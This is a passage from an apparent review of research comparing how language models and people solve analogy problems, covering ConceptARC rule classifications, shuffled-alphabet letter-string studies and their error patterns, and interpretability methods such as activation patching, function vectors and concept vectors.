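Torso and shirt are related as a body part and the clothing that covers it, so the answer is M # M. A solver who looked only at the symbols could just as reasonably answer H, X or Z # Z, each of which completes another pair.

Wrong answers to this problem can have different causes. A solver who answers Z # Z, which has the right form for clothing but belongs to the foot, probably noticed the pattern in the symbols and ignored the words. A solver who answers M, which belongs to the head, may have connected "hat" with "head" but failed to apply the change from body part to clothing. If an error profile put both answers in a single category for incorrect rules, two groups could have the same profile even though one relied on words and the other on symbols.

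In a 2024 study by Musker and colleagues, the best models matched people's accuracy in several conditions. In the word-and-symbol problems, however, the order of the examples affected models more than people, and models had trouble with irrelevant examples. The researchers conclude that models probably solve the problems differently from people. These results may not hold for current models.

### Valid rules that the tester did not intend

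Unintended rules are easiest to find when solvers write them down. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, researchers classified the rules that three models from 2025 gave with their answers to 480 ConceptARC problems, which use simple ideas such as "inside" and "above". They labeled each rule intended, valid but unintended if it fit the examples in some other way, or incorrect if it didn't fit them. In a check on 192 rules, pairs of raters agreed 85% of the time on average.

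In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each color, and removed the first two. This rule fit every example but produced the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the colors that appeared least often and chose the one with the second-lowest number, which happened to give the correct grid.

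The table shows the percentage of grids that came with each type of rule when models received the puzzles as text. Rows may not add up to 100 because some rules were missing or unclear.

| Solver and result | Intended | Valid but unintended | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, correct grids | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 |
| o3, wrong grids | 9.4 | 52.1 | 35.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, correct grids | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
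| Claude Sonnet 4, wrong grids | 29.6 | 20.8 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct grids | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrong grids | 5.8 | 25.3 | 65.3 |
| People, correct grids | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with 7% for people. The human figure rises to 9% if you leave out rules that the researchers couldn't classify. For more than half of its wrong grids, o3 gave a rule that fit all the examples, so it had usually found a real regularity even when its grid was wrong.

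People's errors can't be compared in the same way, because nobody collected the rules behind their wrong grids. People also saw colored pictures, whereas the models received digits, so people had no reason to sort the colors by number. In a small follow-up, the same researchers gave the newer GPT-5.2 symbols such as "?" and "&" instead of digits, and its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77–81% to 63–67%. The drop could mean that the model had been using the order of the digits, but it may also just have had less practice with the symbols.

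An unintended rule that gives the correct answer once may fail on the next grid, so one remedy is to test each rule on more grids. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight open models they tested, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

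The low figure doesn't by itself show that the model's rules were wrong, though many of them may have worked for some grids and not others. A model that always had the right rule but had a 10% chance of a slip on each grid would get all ten grids right in only 35% of the puzzles.

The evidence is better for a small network that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch. It completed 2% of the puzzles after training on three examples of each, and 58% after training on 24. Extra examples eliminate rules that fit the first three by accident, though they could also have helped in other ways.

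### The rule stated and the rule used

All these classifications of rules assume that a model used the rule it wrote down. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* supports this assumption with its finding that the stated rule matched the grid the model produced in 98% of o3's text answers, 92% of Claude's and 94% of Gemini's, including wrong answers.

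A match still doesn't show that the rule produced the grid, because different rules can give the same answer. If the last row of the made-up matrix began 5C 5A, both adding and doubling would give 10B, so a solver who doubled could say they had done either and the stated rule would match the answer. The models also reasoned before they wrote the reply, so they may have settled on a grid first and then described it.

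Asking a model to use its rule in other ways is a tougher check. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle in the usual way, the models had to:

- write a program for the rule
- judge whether new pairs of grids followed it
- make up a pair that did
- repair a pair that didn't
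- work backward from an output grid to a possible input.

The models completed all five extra tasks for only 21–58% of the puzzles, 25 to 52 percentage points below their ordinary scores. Part of that drop is expected, since a model with an independent 90% chance of success at each task would complete all five only 59% of the time. More tellingly, models often contradicted their own rule on the other tasks even when their program for that rule was correct.

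However, Beger and colleagues gave each task in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again from the examples and may have found a different one. GPT-5.4 completed all five tasks for 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets. Some of the contradictions may therefore come from variation between attempts rather than from a difference between the rule a model states and the one it uses. Giving the tasks in one conversation, with the model's program still in view, would help to separate these two causes.

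## Letter-string problems in unfamiliar alphabets

If *abcd* changes to *abce*, a model may change *ijkl* to *ijkm* because it represents the relation "next letter", or because *m* often follows *l* in its training data. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by changing the order of the alphabet, so that the relation stays the same but the familiar sequence no longer helps.

The test came out of a dispute about GPT-3. In the study that introduced digit matrices, Webb and colleagues also gave letter-string problems to GPT-3 and 57 students. GPT-3 was more accurate than the average student on most types of problem, and the researchers concluded that it could solve a broad range of analogies "zero-shot", without any training on the task.

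### The shuffled-alphabet objection

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3's training data might have included similar problems, since a number of web pages discuss them. They put the alphabet in a random order, *xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse*, and printed it above each problem. They also increased the step between letters from one place to two. The table shows the six types of problem from the original study, with an example of each in both alphabets.

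| Type | Ordinary alphabet, one step | Shuffled alphabet, two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | *abcd* to *abcde* | *xylk* to *xylkb* |
| Successor | *abcd* to *abce* | *xylk* to *xylb* |
| Predecessor | *bcde* to *acde* | *lkwb* to *xkwb* |
| Remove a repeated letter | *abbcde* to *abcde* | *ttjqhg* to *tjqhg* |
| Fix the sequence | *abcwe* to *abcde* | *xlwrt* to *xlwft* |
| Sort | *adcbe* to *abcde* | *xlfwt* to *xlwft* |

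The 121 students who took this version did about as well as they had on the original problems. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types and did well only at removing repeated letters and sorting. Those two types only require deleting or rearranging the given letters, whereas the other four require a new letter from the shuffled alphabet. Some of the drop came from the larger step, which also lowered GPT-3's scores in the ordinary alphabet.

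*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced the term "counterfactual tasks" for variants like these, which keep the procedure but change the usual conditions. A model with a general procedure should do about as well on them as on the originals, while one that relies on the usual conditions should do worse.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied the amount of shuffling by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters. They also tested an ordered list of symbols in place of letters, and kept the step at one place throughout. People's accuracy hardly changed between alphabets. The accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell when the letters were out of order, and fell further with symbols. Across all the alphabets, people averaged 75% correct, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%.

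People coped with the new alphabets only when the problems were easy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the fuller version of the study, included problems whose targets also differed in form from the source, for instance by being longer or in reverse order. On these problems, people's accuracy fell to 36%, while GPT-4's was 27%. People also did much worse with symbols than with letters.

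### Analogy or counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) reply in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the models failed at a step before the analogy. To see that one letter is two places after another in a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to find both positions, and language models of the time were bad at counting items in a list.

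One test used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In one problem, *qahv* changes to *qahm*, and the model has to change *kwbf* in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a program to look up each letter's position in the unfamiliar alphabet, counting from zero. It found *v* at 15 and *m* at 17, and concluded that the last letter moves forward two places. It then found *f* at 6, replaced it with the letter at 8, and gave the correct answer, *kwbt*.

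When GPT-4 could run code, its accuracy was not detectably different from people's (p = 0.92). Without code, it solved 21.7% of the problems. When the researchers told the code-running version not to use code, it solved 22.5%, so running code explained the improvement. Chain of thought also helped, but much less. When asked directly how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time.

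In the first version of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) describe an unplanned result that supports their explanation. On ten problems that required extending a sequence by a step of two, GPT-4 could use code but used it to measure the step only once, and it got that problem right. It answered the other nine as if the step were one and got them wrong.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* answers that solving the problems doesn't require knowing the letters' positions. A solver needs to know which letter comes after *f*, but not that *f* is the seventh letter. Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately kept arithmetic out of letter-string problems. Lewis and Mitchell's own checks seem to support this answer, because GPT-4 could name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet almost every time.

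However, an analogy requires both naming the letter after *v* and working out how *v* and *m* are related, which is harder. GPT-4 could name the next letter but usually couldn't work out how two letters were related, so difficulty with counting remains a plausible explanation of its failures on letter strings.

Difficulty counting through an alphabet can't explain some of the models' other failures, which occurred on tasks that don't require such counting. In the same study, GPT-4's accuracy on digit matrices fell from 81% to 48% when the blank could be anywhere in the grid instead of always in the last cell, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. On story problems, GPT-4 chose the better match 18 times out of 18 when it came first and 13 times out of 18 when it came second, while people scored 78% in both cases.

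Replacing the digits in the matrices with symbols, however, barely affected GPT-4 (79%). Those problems left out progressions, so solving them did not require knowing the order of the symbols. Unfamiliar symbols alone are evidently not enough to cause failure.

The two sides also disagree about what success with code means. Webb and colleagues point out that GPT-4 wrote code without being told to, and that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, which psychologists call re-representation. That is a fair defense of the model and code as one system. But once converted, the problem is about ordinary numbers, which GPT-4 handles well, so the result doesn't show that the model's own representation of "next" works in a new alphabet. Petersen and colleagues count re-representation among the things the GPT models failed at without code.

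### The errors in shuffled alphabets

Lewis and Mitchell sorted 184 wrong answers from people and about 160 from each of two models. The examples in the table are all answers to "*abcd* changes to *abce*, what does *ijkl* change to?" The figures are percentages of the wrong answers in each sample.

| Type of error | Example | People | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative rule, which fits the source | *ijke* | 38.6 | 5.8 | 22.0 |
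| Incorrect rule, which doesn't fit the source | *ijklm* | 14.7 | 31.0 | 32.7 |
| Wrong, but related to the target | *ijkq* | 34.2 | 55.5 | 42.7 |
| Completely wrong | *zyxb* | 12.5 | 7.7 | 2.7 |

People's most common error was to apply a rule that fit the source but was not the intended one. Some of these answers were literal, such as *ijke*, which replaces the last letter with *e*. Others were more inventive, with some people treating the repair of a sequence as moving a letter a certain number of places. For example, when *bfghi* changes to *efghi*, *b* moves three places to *e*, so the same rule would turn the *h* in the target *hirkl* into *k*. The models' alternative rules were almost all literal.

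People and the models also applied different incorrect rules. People mostly used a rule from another problem type, such as adding a letter instead of changing one. The models added two letters, reversed the target, repeated it unchanged or used the ordinary alphabet instead of the new one.

The last of these is the most informative, because a model that follows *r* with *s* when the shuffled alphabet has *q* there is applying "next letter" to the ordinary alphabet. Its representation of the relation may be tied to the alphabet it learned in training. The researchers don't say how often this happened, and their "incorrect rule" category combines it with repeating the target, which is source perseveration.

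The percentages also don't measure how common each kind of error was overall. For each model, the researchers sampled five wrong answers from every combination of problem type and alphabet, so a combination that caused few errors counted as much as one that caused many.

According to Webb and colleagues, letting GPT-4 run code made its errors more like people's, because 38% of those errors followed a valid alternative rule. In one sorting problem, *xklyw* changes to *xylkw*, and the solver must change *hrqaj* in the same way. Sorting by the shuffled alphabet gives *jrqah*, but an alternative rule, swapping the second and fourth letters, also fits the first pair and gives *haqrj*.

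The match with people's 39% may be a coincidence. The figure was 46% in the first version of the reply, where 22 of the 23 valid alternatives came from two problem types, sorting and fixing a sequence. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how many errors a solver makes on those two types.

### Children, adults and four models

Stevenson and colleagues compared 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four AI models from 2024, running each model about 55 times. The people and models were each given five problems in the Latin alphabet, five in the Greek alphabet and five with an ordered list of keyboard symbols. The rules were the same in all three sets, and the alphabet was always shown. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

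| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

In the Latin alphabet, GPT-4o did nearly as well as adults. With symbols, every model did worse than the children. Adults' and children's performance did not differ significantly between alphabets, but every model got significantly worse at each step from Latin to Greek to symbols.

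Practice may have helped people, because they encountered the same rules in the same order three times. The models could also have benefited from practice, since each prompt included the earlier problems and the model's own answers. But the researchers limited the models' replies to ten tokens, so the models couldn't reason in writing before answering.

The order of the symbols also mattered for Claude and Gemma. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers arranged the symbols by the numeric codes that computers use for them. Claude's accuracy rose from 40% to 72%, the same as its score in Greek, and Gemma's rose from 4% to 36%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 60%. Claude and Gemma may have learned something about the code order in training, which would mean they needed a familiar sequence and not just familiar symbols.

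The printed list of symbols in the materials has `?` between `{` and `=`, but the answer key treats `=` as the symbol right after `{`. The adults' high scores suggest they saw a list that matched the key. If the models saw the printed one, some of their correct answers would have counted as wrong.

### Two control tasks

Stevenson and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they couldn't work out the order of the new alphabets. They showed the models each alphabet and asked which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. All the models did better with one place than with two. Claude did well in all three alphabets, and GPT-4o did well in Latin and Greek. Both still got worse at the analogies in alphabets where they could answer these questions, so difficulty with the order can't fully explain the failures. It may explain much of Llama's failure, since Llama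 did well on the questions in Latin and Greek but not with symbols.

The second control used analogies with a single rule, such as "*c* changes to *d*, what does *h* change to?" All four models could apply every rule in the Latin alphabet. With symbols, they could still double a character, but they had trouble moving back one place or forward two. Moving forward one place was sometimes easier.

Unlike doubling a character, moving along an alphabet depends on its order. The researchers conclude that the models didn't transfer the concept of an alphabet as an ordered list to new lists. This fits with *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, which found no stable internal representation of "next" or "previous". Training may explain why moving forward is easier for models than moving back, since they learn by predicting what comes next. But children also found the problem that required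 moving back the hardest, with 38% correct, so that difficulty isn't unique to models.

### Five answers to one problem

The new alphabets also change which wrong answers are easy to produce. If *ab* changes to *acc*, what does *gh* change to? The change from *ab* to *acc* combines two rules, moving *b* forward one place and doubling the result.

| Answer | Category | Rule the solver may have used | Requires alphabetical order? |
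|---|---|---|---|
| *gii* | Correct | next letter, then double it | yes |
| *gi* | One rule | next letter | yes |
| *ghh* | One rule | double the last letter | no |
| *gcc* | Literal rule | replace the last letter with *cc* | no |
| *gh* | Copy rule | leave the target unchanged | no |

A solver who doesn't know the order of the alphabet can still give any of the last three answers, so these answers should become more common in unfamiliar alphabets even if the solver can find and combine relations. Stevenson and colleagues combine the three alphabets in their error figures, so the figures don't show whether this happened. The last column of the table gives literal answers as a share of wrong answers, and the other columns give percentages of all responses.

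| Group | Correct | Literal rule | One rule | Incorrect rule | Copy rule | Other | Literal share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 89 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Children | 66 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 58 | 5 | 19 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 38 | 21 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 13 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 60 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

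Another 5% of the children's responses were empty. No adult or child used the literal rule, but every model did. Literal answers made up more than a third of GPT-4o's errors, while Claude's most common error was applying only one of the rules. Hardly anyone copied a whole string.

Children's wrong answers were usually further from the expected one than the models' were. For example, if *cd* changes to *bd*, then *mmnn* should change to *llnn*. Three children answered *mm*, while GPT-4o answered *lmmn* six times. The researchers suggest that children may have been using strategies that aren't analogical, which the study's categories would have missed.

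### Is *gcc* an error?

A literal answer is arguably not an error, because the literal rule fits the only example given. That rule is also simpler than the intended one, since it works without an alphabet. Stevenson and colleagues say that literal answers could count as correct, and Lewis and Mitchell class them as following alternative rules, not incorrect ones. A model that answers *gcc* may be able to use "next letter" even though it applied a different rule.

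The case against *gcc* depends on what else the solver has been told. The models in this study saw the ordered alphabet with every problem, but they didn't need it to apply the literal rule. Their instructions also included a worked example in which *a* changes to *b*, so *j* changes to *k*. Under the literal rule, *j* would have changed to *b*, so the example showed the models that this kind of rule was not wanted. None of the children gave a literal answer, even though they didn't get that example.

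It seems fair, then, to count *gcc* as an error in this study. Counting literal answers as errors is harder to justify for Lewis and Mitchell's models, because their prompts contained no worked example and some of the people they tested gave literal answers too. A second source pair would rule out the literal reading. If *ab* changes to *acc* and *de* changes to *dff*, no single literal replacement fits both.

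Either way, *gcc* shows only that the solver didn't use "next letter", not that it can't represent it.

### Results from 2026

The models in these letter-string studies date from 2024 or earlier. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five newer models on Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet problems. Each model attempted 600 problems with a step of one and 600 with a step of two. The table gives each model's percentage correct, along with its worst problem type at a step of two.

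| Model | One step | Two steps | Worst type at two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 | extend the sequence (93) |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 | fix the sequence (48) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 | sort (30) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 | fix the sequence (3) |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 | fix the sequence (7) |

People in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues scored 51.5% at the larger step, lower than four of the five models. GPT-5.4 largely avoids the difficulty that GPT-4 had without code, solving 89% of the one-step problems even at low reasoning effort. Failure in a shuffled alphabet is therefore not a general limit of language models, although GLM-5.3 still lost half its accuracy when the step grew from one place to two.

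Long and colleagues used a single shuffled alphabet, the one Hodel and West published in 2023. The problems have been available to download for years, so newer models may have trained on them. Using a new random alphabet would rule this out. When Webb and colleagues tried one with GPT-4 and code, the results hardly changed.

The low scores also need careful interpretation, because Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer. Qwen3.8-27B averaged about 75% on the other five types at the larger step, so it could use the shuffled alphabet. It may have scored 3% on fixing sequences because it followed a different rule. If *xlwrt* changes to *xlwft*, the intended answer for *tjphg* is *tjqhg*, which restores the order. But a solver could also replace the fourth letter with *f* and answer *tjpfg*. With code and a step of two, all ten of GPT-4's errors on this type followed a valid alternative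 rule. Sorting Qwen's wrong answers the same way would show whether it failed to find a relation or found one the testers hadn't intended.

Small models struggle to find the preceding letter even in the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested a Gemma model and a Qwen model on three-letter problems. With two examples in the prompt, both largely solved the successor problems, but predecessor problems such as *bcd* to *acd* were harder. Gemma got the unchanged third letter right every time but the changed first letter right only 24% of the time. It had learned which part of the string to keep, and its errors were concentrated in the letter that required the predecessor relation.

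## Failing to find a relation versus failing to apply it

The small Gemma model kept the unchanged letter of each string but usually got the changed one wrong. It may not have identified the "previous letter" relation in the source, or it may have identified the relation but been unable to use it on a new string. In Sternberg's terms, the first is a failure of inference and the second a failure of application. Either can lead to the same wrong answer, so researchers have started to look inside models for a representation of the relation.

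*The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to distinguish failing to find a relation from failing to apply it. One of its problems is "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to ?", where the relation is "author of" and the answer is George Orwell.

### Removing ignorance and shortcuts

A model that doesn't know who wrote *1984* will fail the analogy "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", however well it handles relations. The researchers built 50,000 analogies from a large database of related pairs. For each model, they kept only the analogies for which it knew both facts. In this example, the model had to complete both "The author of *Persuasion* is" and "The author of *1984* is".

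A second filter removed problems that the model could solve without the source relation. The researchers deleted "Jane Austen" or the whole first pair from the prompt, and discarded the analogy if the model still answered "George Orwell". This is the control that Goswami and Brown used with children, applied to each problem separately.

Llama-2-13B solved 47% of the 1,733 analogies left after filtering, Gemma-7B solved 43% of 1,753, and Qwen2.5-14B solved 57% of 2,600, so knowing both facts was often not enough. These scores somewhat understate the models' ability, because the second filter removes only problems that the model can already answer. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models of 2026 can do.

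### Where the relation goes missing

Lee and colleagues tested which words the answer depended on, using 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each model. They blocked the last token of the prompt from attending to one earlier position at a time, across several neighboring layers.

Blocking A (*Persuasion*) made little difference. A language model reads from left to right, so its representation of A can't include a relation to a word it hasn't reached yet. Blocking B (Jane Austen) or C (*1984*) in the middle and upper layers did much more damage. When the model was wrong, its answer also depended heavily on the linking word "as", which suggested that this word was either receiving the wrong information or failing to pass on the right information.

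The researchers used Patchscopes to find out what B and C contained. This method inserts a token's numbers into a second prompt, in place of a word, and lets the model continue. The prompt for reading attributes lists short descriptions, such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East", and the model describes whatever the inserted numbers represent. The prompt for reading the relation in B lists labeled pairs, such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of", followed by "*Persuasion* is to" and the inserted numbers. If the model continues with "author of", the researchers count the relation as present.

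Attributes were readable about as often in wrong answers as in right ones, but relations were readable much less often in wrong answers. When the models failed, they typically still encoded information about Jane Austen, but not that she wrote *Persuasion*.

The attribute test was easier to pass, because a description counted if it mentioned any name from a long list of related names. The relation prompt for B also contained A, and the one for C contained the correct answer, so the model could have worked out the relation afresh from the second prompt. The model had this help for both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't obviously explain the gap between them, but the method may overstate how often B or C already contained the relation.

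### Repairing wrong answers

Lee and colleagues then tried two repairs on wrong answers involving authors, composers and official languages. They first swapped in a new source pair with the same relation, taken from an analogy the model had solved. If the answer was still wrong, they used activation patching to copy the model's activations at B to the word "as". They tried every combination of layers and reported the best one.

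| Model | Wrong answers corrected by a new first pair | Remaining wrong answers corrected by patching | Corrected by either | Corrected by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3% | 25.9% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.4% | 38.1% | 61.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6% | 30.5% | 55.3% | 44.7% |

The researchers interpret the first column as failures to extract the relation and the second as failures to apply it, since in the second the information was in B and only had to reach the rest of the sentence. Patching worked best when they copied into the early layers at the word "as", because the later layers could then use the copied information.

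Neither repair isolates the cause of the error. Some wrong answers might turn right after any change to the prompt, so swapping the first pair needs a control that uses first pairs from other failed analogies. Patching copies everything in B's activations, including the attributes, and choosing the best of many layer combinations inflates the result. A useful control would patch in a B term from a different relation. I trust the table as evidence that both failures happen, but not as an estimate of how often each happens.

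Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who they say find it hard to extract a relation but fairly easy to apply one. That doesn't seem to be true of the young children Glady, French and Thibaut tested, who improved only slightly when they named the relation between A and B first.

### Aligning two stories

The same study looked at analogies between stories. For example, missing a train but meeting a dear friend is like getting injured but coming back stronger, because in both, something good comes of a misfortune. In each of 360 questions, the models chose between an analogous story and a lure that shared many nouns with the source story. The models answered every question twice, once with the options in each order, and had to be right both times. Llama-2-13b-chat got 42% of the questions right, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 55% and Gemma-2-9B-it 61%, compared with 25% for guessing.

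To measure how well a model lined up two stories, the researchers compared its numbers for every token in one story with those for every token in the other. Two tokens are a mutual best match if each is the other's most similar token by cosine similarity. For stories of m and n tokens, the alignment score is

MAS = (number of mutual best matches) / min(m, n)

In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs", although the words have little in common.

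When the models chose correctly, the source aligned better with the analogous story than with the lure, especially in the middle layers. When they failed, the source aligned better with the lure in most layers and only slightly better with the analogous story in the middle ones. This looks like surface mapping in the models' internal representations. But some of these failures may reflect a preference for a position rather than for the lure, because a model that always picked the first option would also fail every question.

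A probe also distinguished analogous pairs from lure pairs with 82.9% accuracy, averaged over layers 20 to 30. This is weaker evidence that the model represents the analogy, because the lures were chosen for their shared nouns. A probe could do well by picking the pair with less word overlap.

### Information that never reaches the answer

If a model can represent a relation without using it, a probe should sometimes succeed where the model's own answer fails. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with models' own answers on two ranking tasks. One task is to find parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened". The other is to find stories that illustrate the same proverb. The score is mean average precision, which reaches 1 when all the true matches are at the top of the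 ranking.

| Model and method | Parallel phrases | Parallel stories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, probe | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, prompt | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompt | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The first column may not show that the small model has information it can't express, because the probe may have detected position in the text rather than the parallel itself. Parallel phrases tend to be close together in a sermon, and a ranking based only on distance scored 0.98, higher than the probe. The prompted model didn't have this cue because its prompts deliberately listed the candidates in random order.

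On the stories, the prompted Llama ranked a true match above a false one only 49% of the time, about what chance would give. The probe and the prompt may agree only because both failed to find the analogy.

Clearer examples of this distinction come from tasks other than analogy. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), probes read the direction of cause and effect from three models with at least 94% accuracy. The models often answered yes-or-no questions about that direction incorrectly, but were nearly always right when they could choose between two options. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traces a counting error to a single component that overwrites a correct count with a fixed wrong one. That analysis used only one prompt per condition, but it locates the failure much more precisely than a probe can.

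The reverse also happens, where a probe finds a relation that has little effect on the model's output. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) used patching to test features its probes had identified, and found strong causal effects only in Llama 3.1.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

Instead of searching for a relation one word at a time, researchers can look for a single list of numbers that stands for it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts full of examples, such as pairs of antonyms, and used activation patching to find the attention heads that did most to produce the right answer. The function vector is the sum

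v = Σ ā_h

where ā_h is the average output of head h at the last token and the sum covers the few heads with the largest effects (ten in a model called GPT-J).

Adding this vector about a third of the way through the network makes a model carry out the task without examples. Over six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. The test included only words that the models could handle when given examples. Both models are old, but the method is still in use, and *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) connects these vectors to attention heads that continue abstract patterns.

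A function vector can evidently make a model apply a relation, but the vector for a given relation varies with the question format. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, function vectors for antonyms in multiple-choice questions resembled those for other relations in that format, but not those for antonyms in open questions.

The same paper introduced concept vectors, which are built from different heads. For each head, the researchers measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts. They then correlated these similarities with an ideal pattern, in which a pair scores 1 if the prompts share a relation and 0 if they don't. The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest correlations. For a given verbal relation, such as "antonym", concept vectors had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice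 questions.

The follow-up by Opiełka and colleagues includes an example of this difference. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". Without intervention, the model favored the French translation (49%) over "sweet" (2%). They then added antonym vectors taken from prompts in three formats. The table shows which continuation gained the most probability, in percentage points.

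| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open question | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French, open question | start of a French word (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| English, multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector carried the format along with the relation, while the concept vector produced "sweet" every time. But concept vectors can only strengthen a relation that is already in the prompt. Without examples, they got Llama 3.1 70B to produce the right answer only 2% of the time in the earlier study, compared with 58% for function vectors.

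Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vectors may detect a relation and function vectors carry it out. If so, the two would correspond closely to extraction and application, and a wrong answer with an intact concept vector would suggest that the model had failed to apply the relation. The earlier paper found accurate concept vectors in some cases where the model answered wrongly. But some of those answers may have been reasonable antonyms that the scoring didn't accept, and the researchers hadn't first checked that the model knew the words. Opiełka and colleagues also suggest an alternative, that the concept-vector heads are a backup the model doesn't normally use. It isn't yet known which explanation is right.

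### The missing "next"

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* found no stable vector for "next" or "previous". The researchers tested each relation in three forms. One used familiar lists, as in Monday to Tuesday, and the other two used rows of letters or words in which the model had to name the item just before or after an asterisk. The best head's outputs correlated with the ideal pattern at no more than 0.16, compared with 0.75 for the verbal relations.

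Llama 3.1 70B still got 98% of the familiar lists and 62% of the rows right. It could apply "next" in each setting, but apparently without one representation that covered them all, since its concept vectors formed a separate cluster for each task. On letter strings, its accuracy was 35% in the ordinary alphabet and zero in alphabets where 10 or more letters had moved, though each alphabet had only 20 problems.

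The method detects only representations that appear as similar directions in a head's output, so the model might encode "next" in a way the method misses. Also, "the day after Monday" and "the letter to the right of the asterisk" may not be the same relation in the sense that "opposite" is the same in English and French.

*Successor Heads* (2023) complicates this picture. It describes attention heads that turn an item in a list into the next one. In Pythia-1.4B, a small model, the features these heads act on were partly shared between numbers, days and months, and the researchers could use them to steer the model from one kind of list to another. Each item seems to be represented with something like a position number, such as 2 for February. Such a mechanism would work well on memorized lists but not on a shuffled alphabet, whose order the model hasn't memorized. This fits the errors in which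 models continued the ordinary alphabet instead of the new one.

### One relation, opposite effects

Even a representation that transfers to new items may not always shift the answer the same way. In *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, Shu (2026) gave small models facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue" and asked about one of the two people. Shu extracted a direction from the models' activity that represented how the two colors were related and carried over to new names.

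Adding the same direction at the same strength to Qwen2.5-1.5B helped it choose the right person's color in one type of prompt and hindered it in another. The effects were tiny, about 0.003 and −0.002 in the model's raw scores, and the two prompt types also had different answer words. In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect was positive in both prompt types. If the result holds up, you can't tell from finding a relation inside a model which way it will move the answer, and a patch that corrects errors in one prompt format could cause them in another.

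### Which failure should produce which error

It is tempting to match each failure with one class of error, but the *1984* problem shows why that doesn't work.

| What went wrong | Possible answer | Class of error |
|---|---|---|
| No relation extracted | Big Brother | surface mapping |
| No relation extracted | Jane Austen | source perseveration |
| Wrong relation extracted | 1949, the year of publication | relational substitution |
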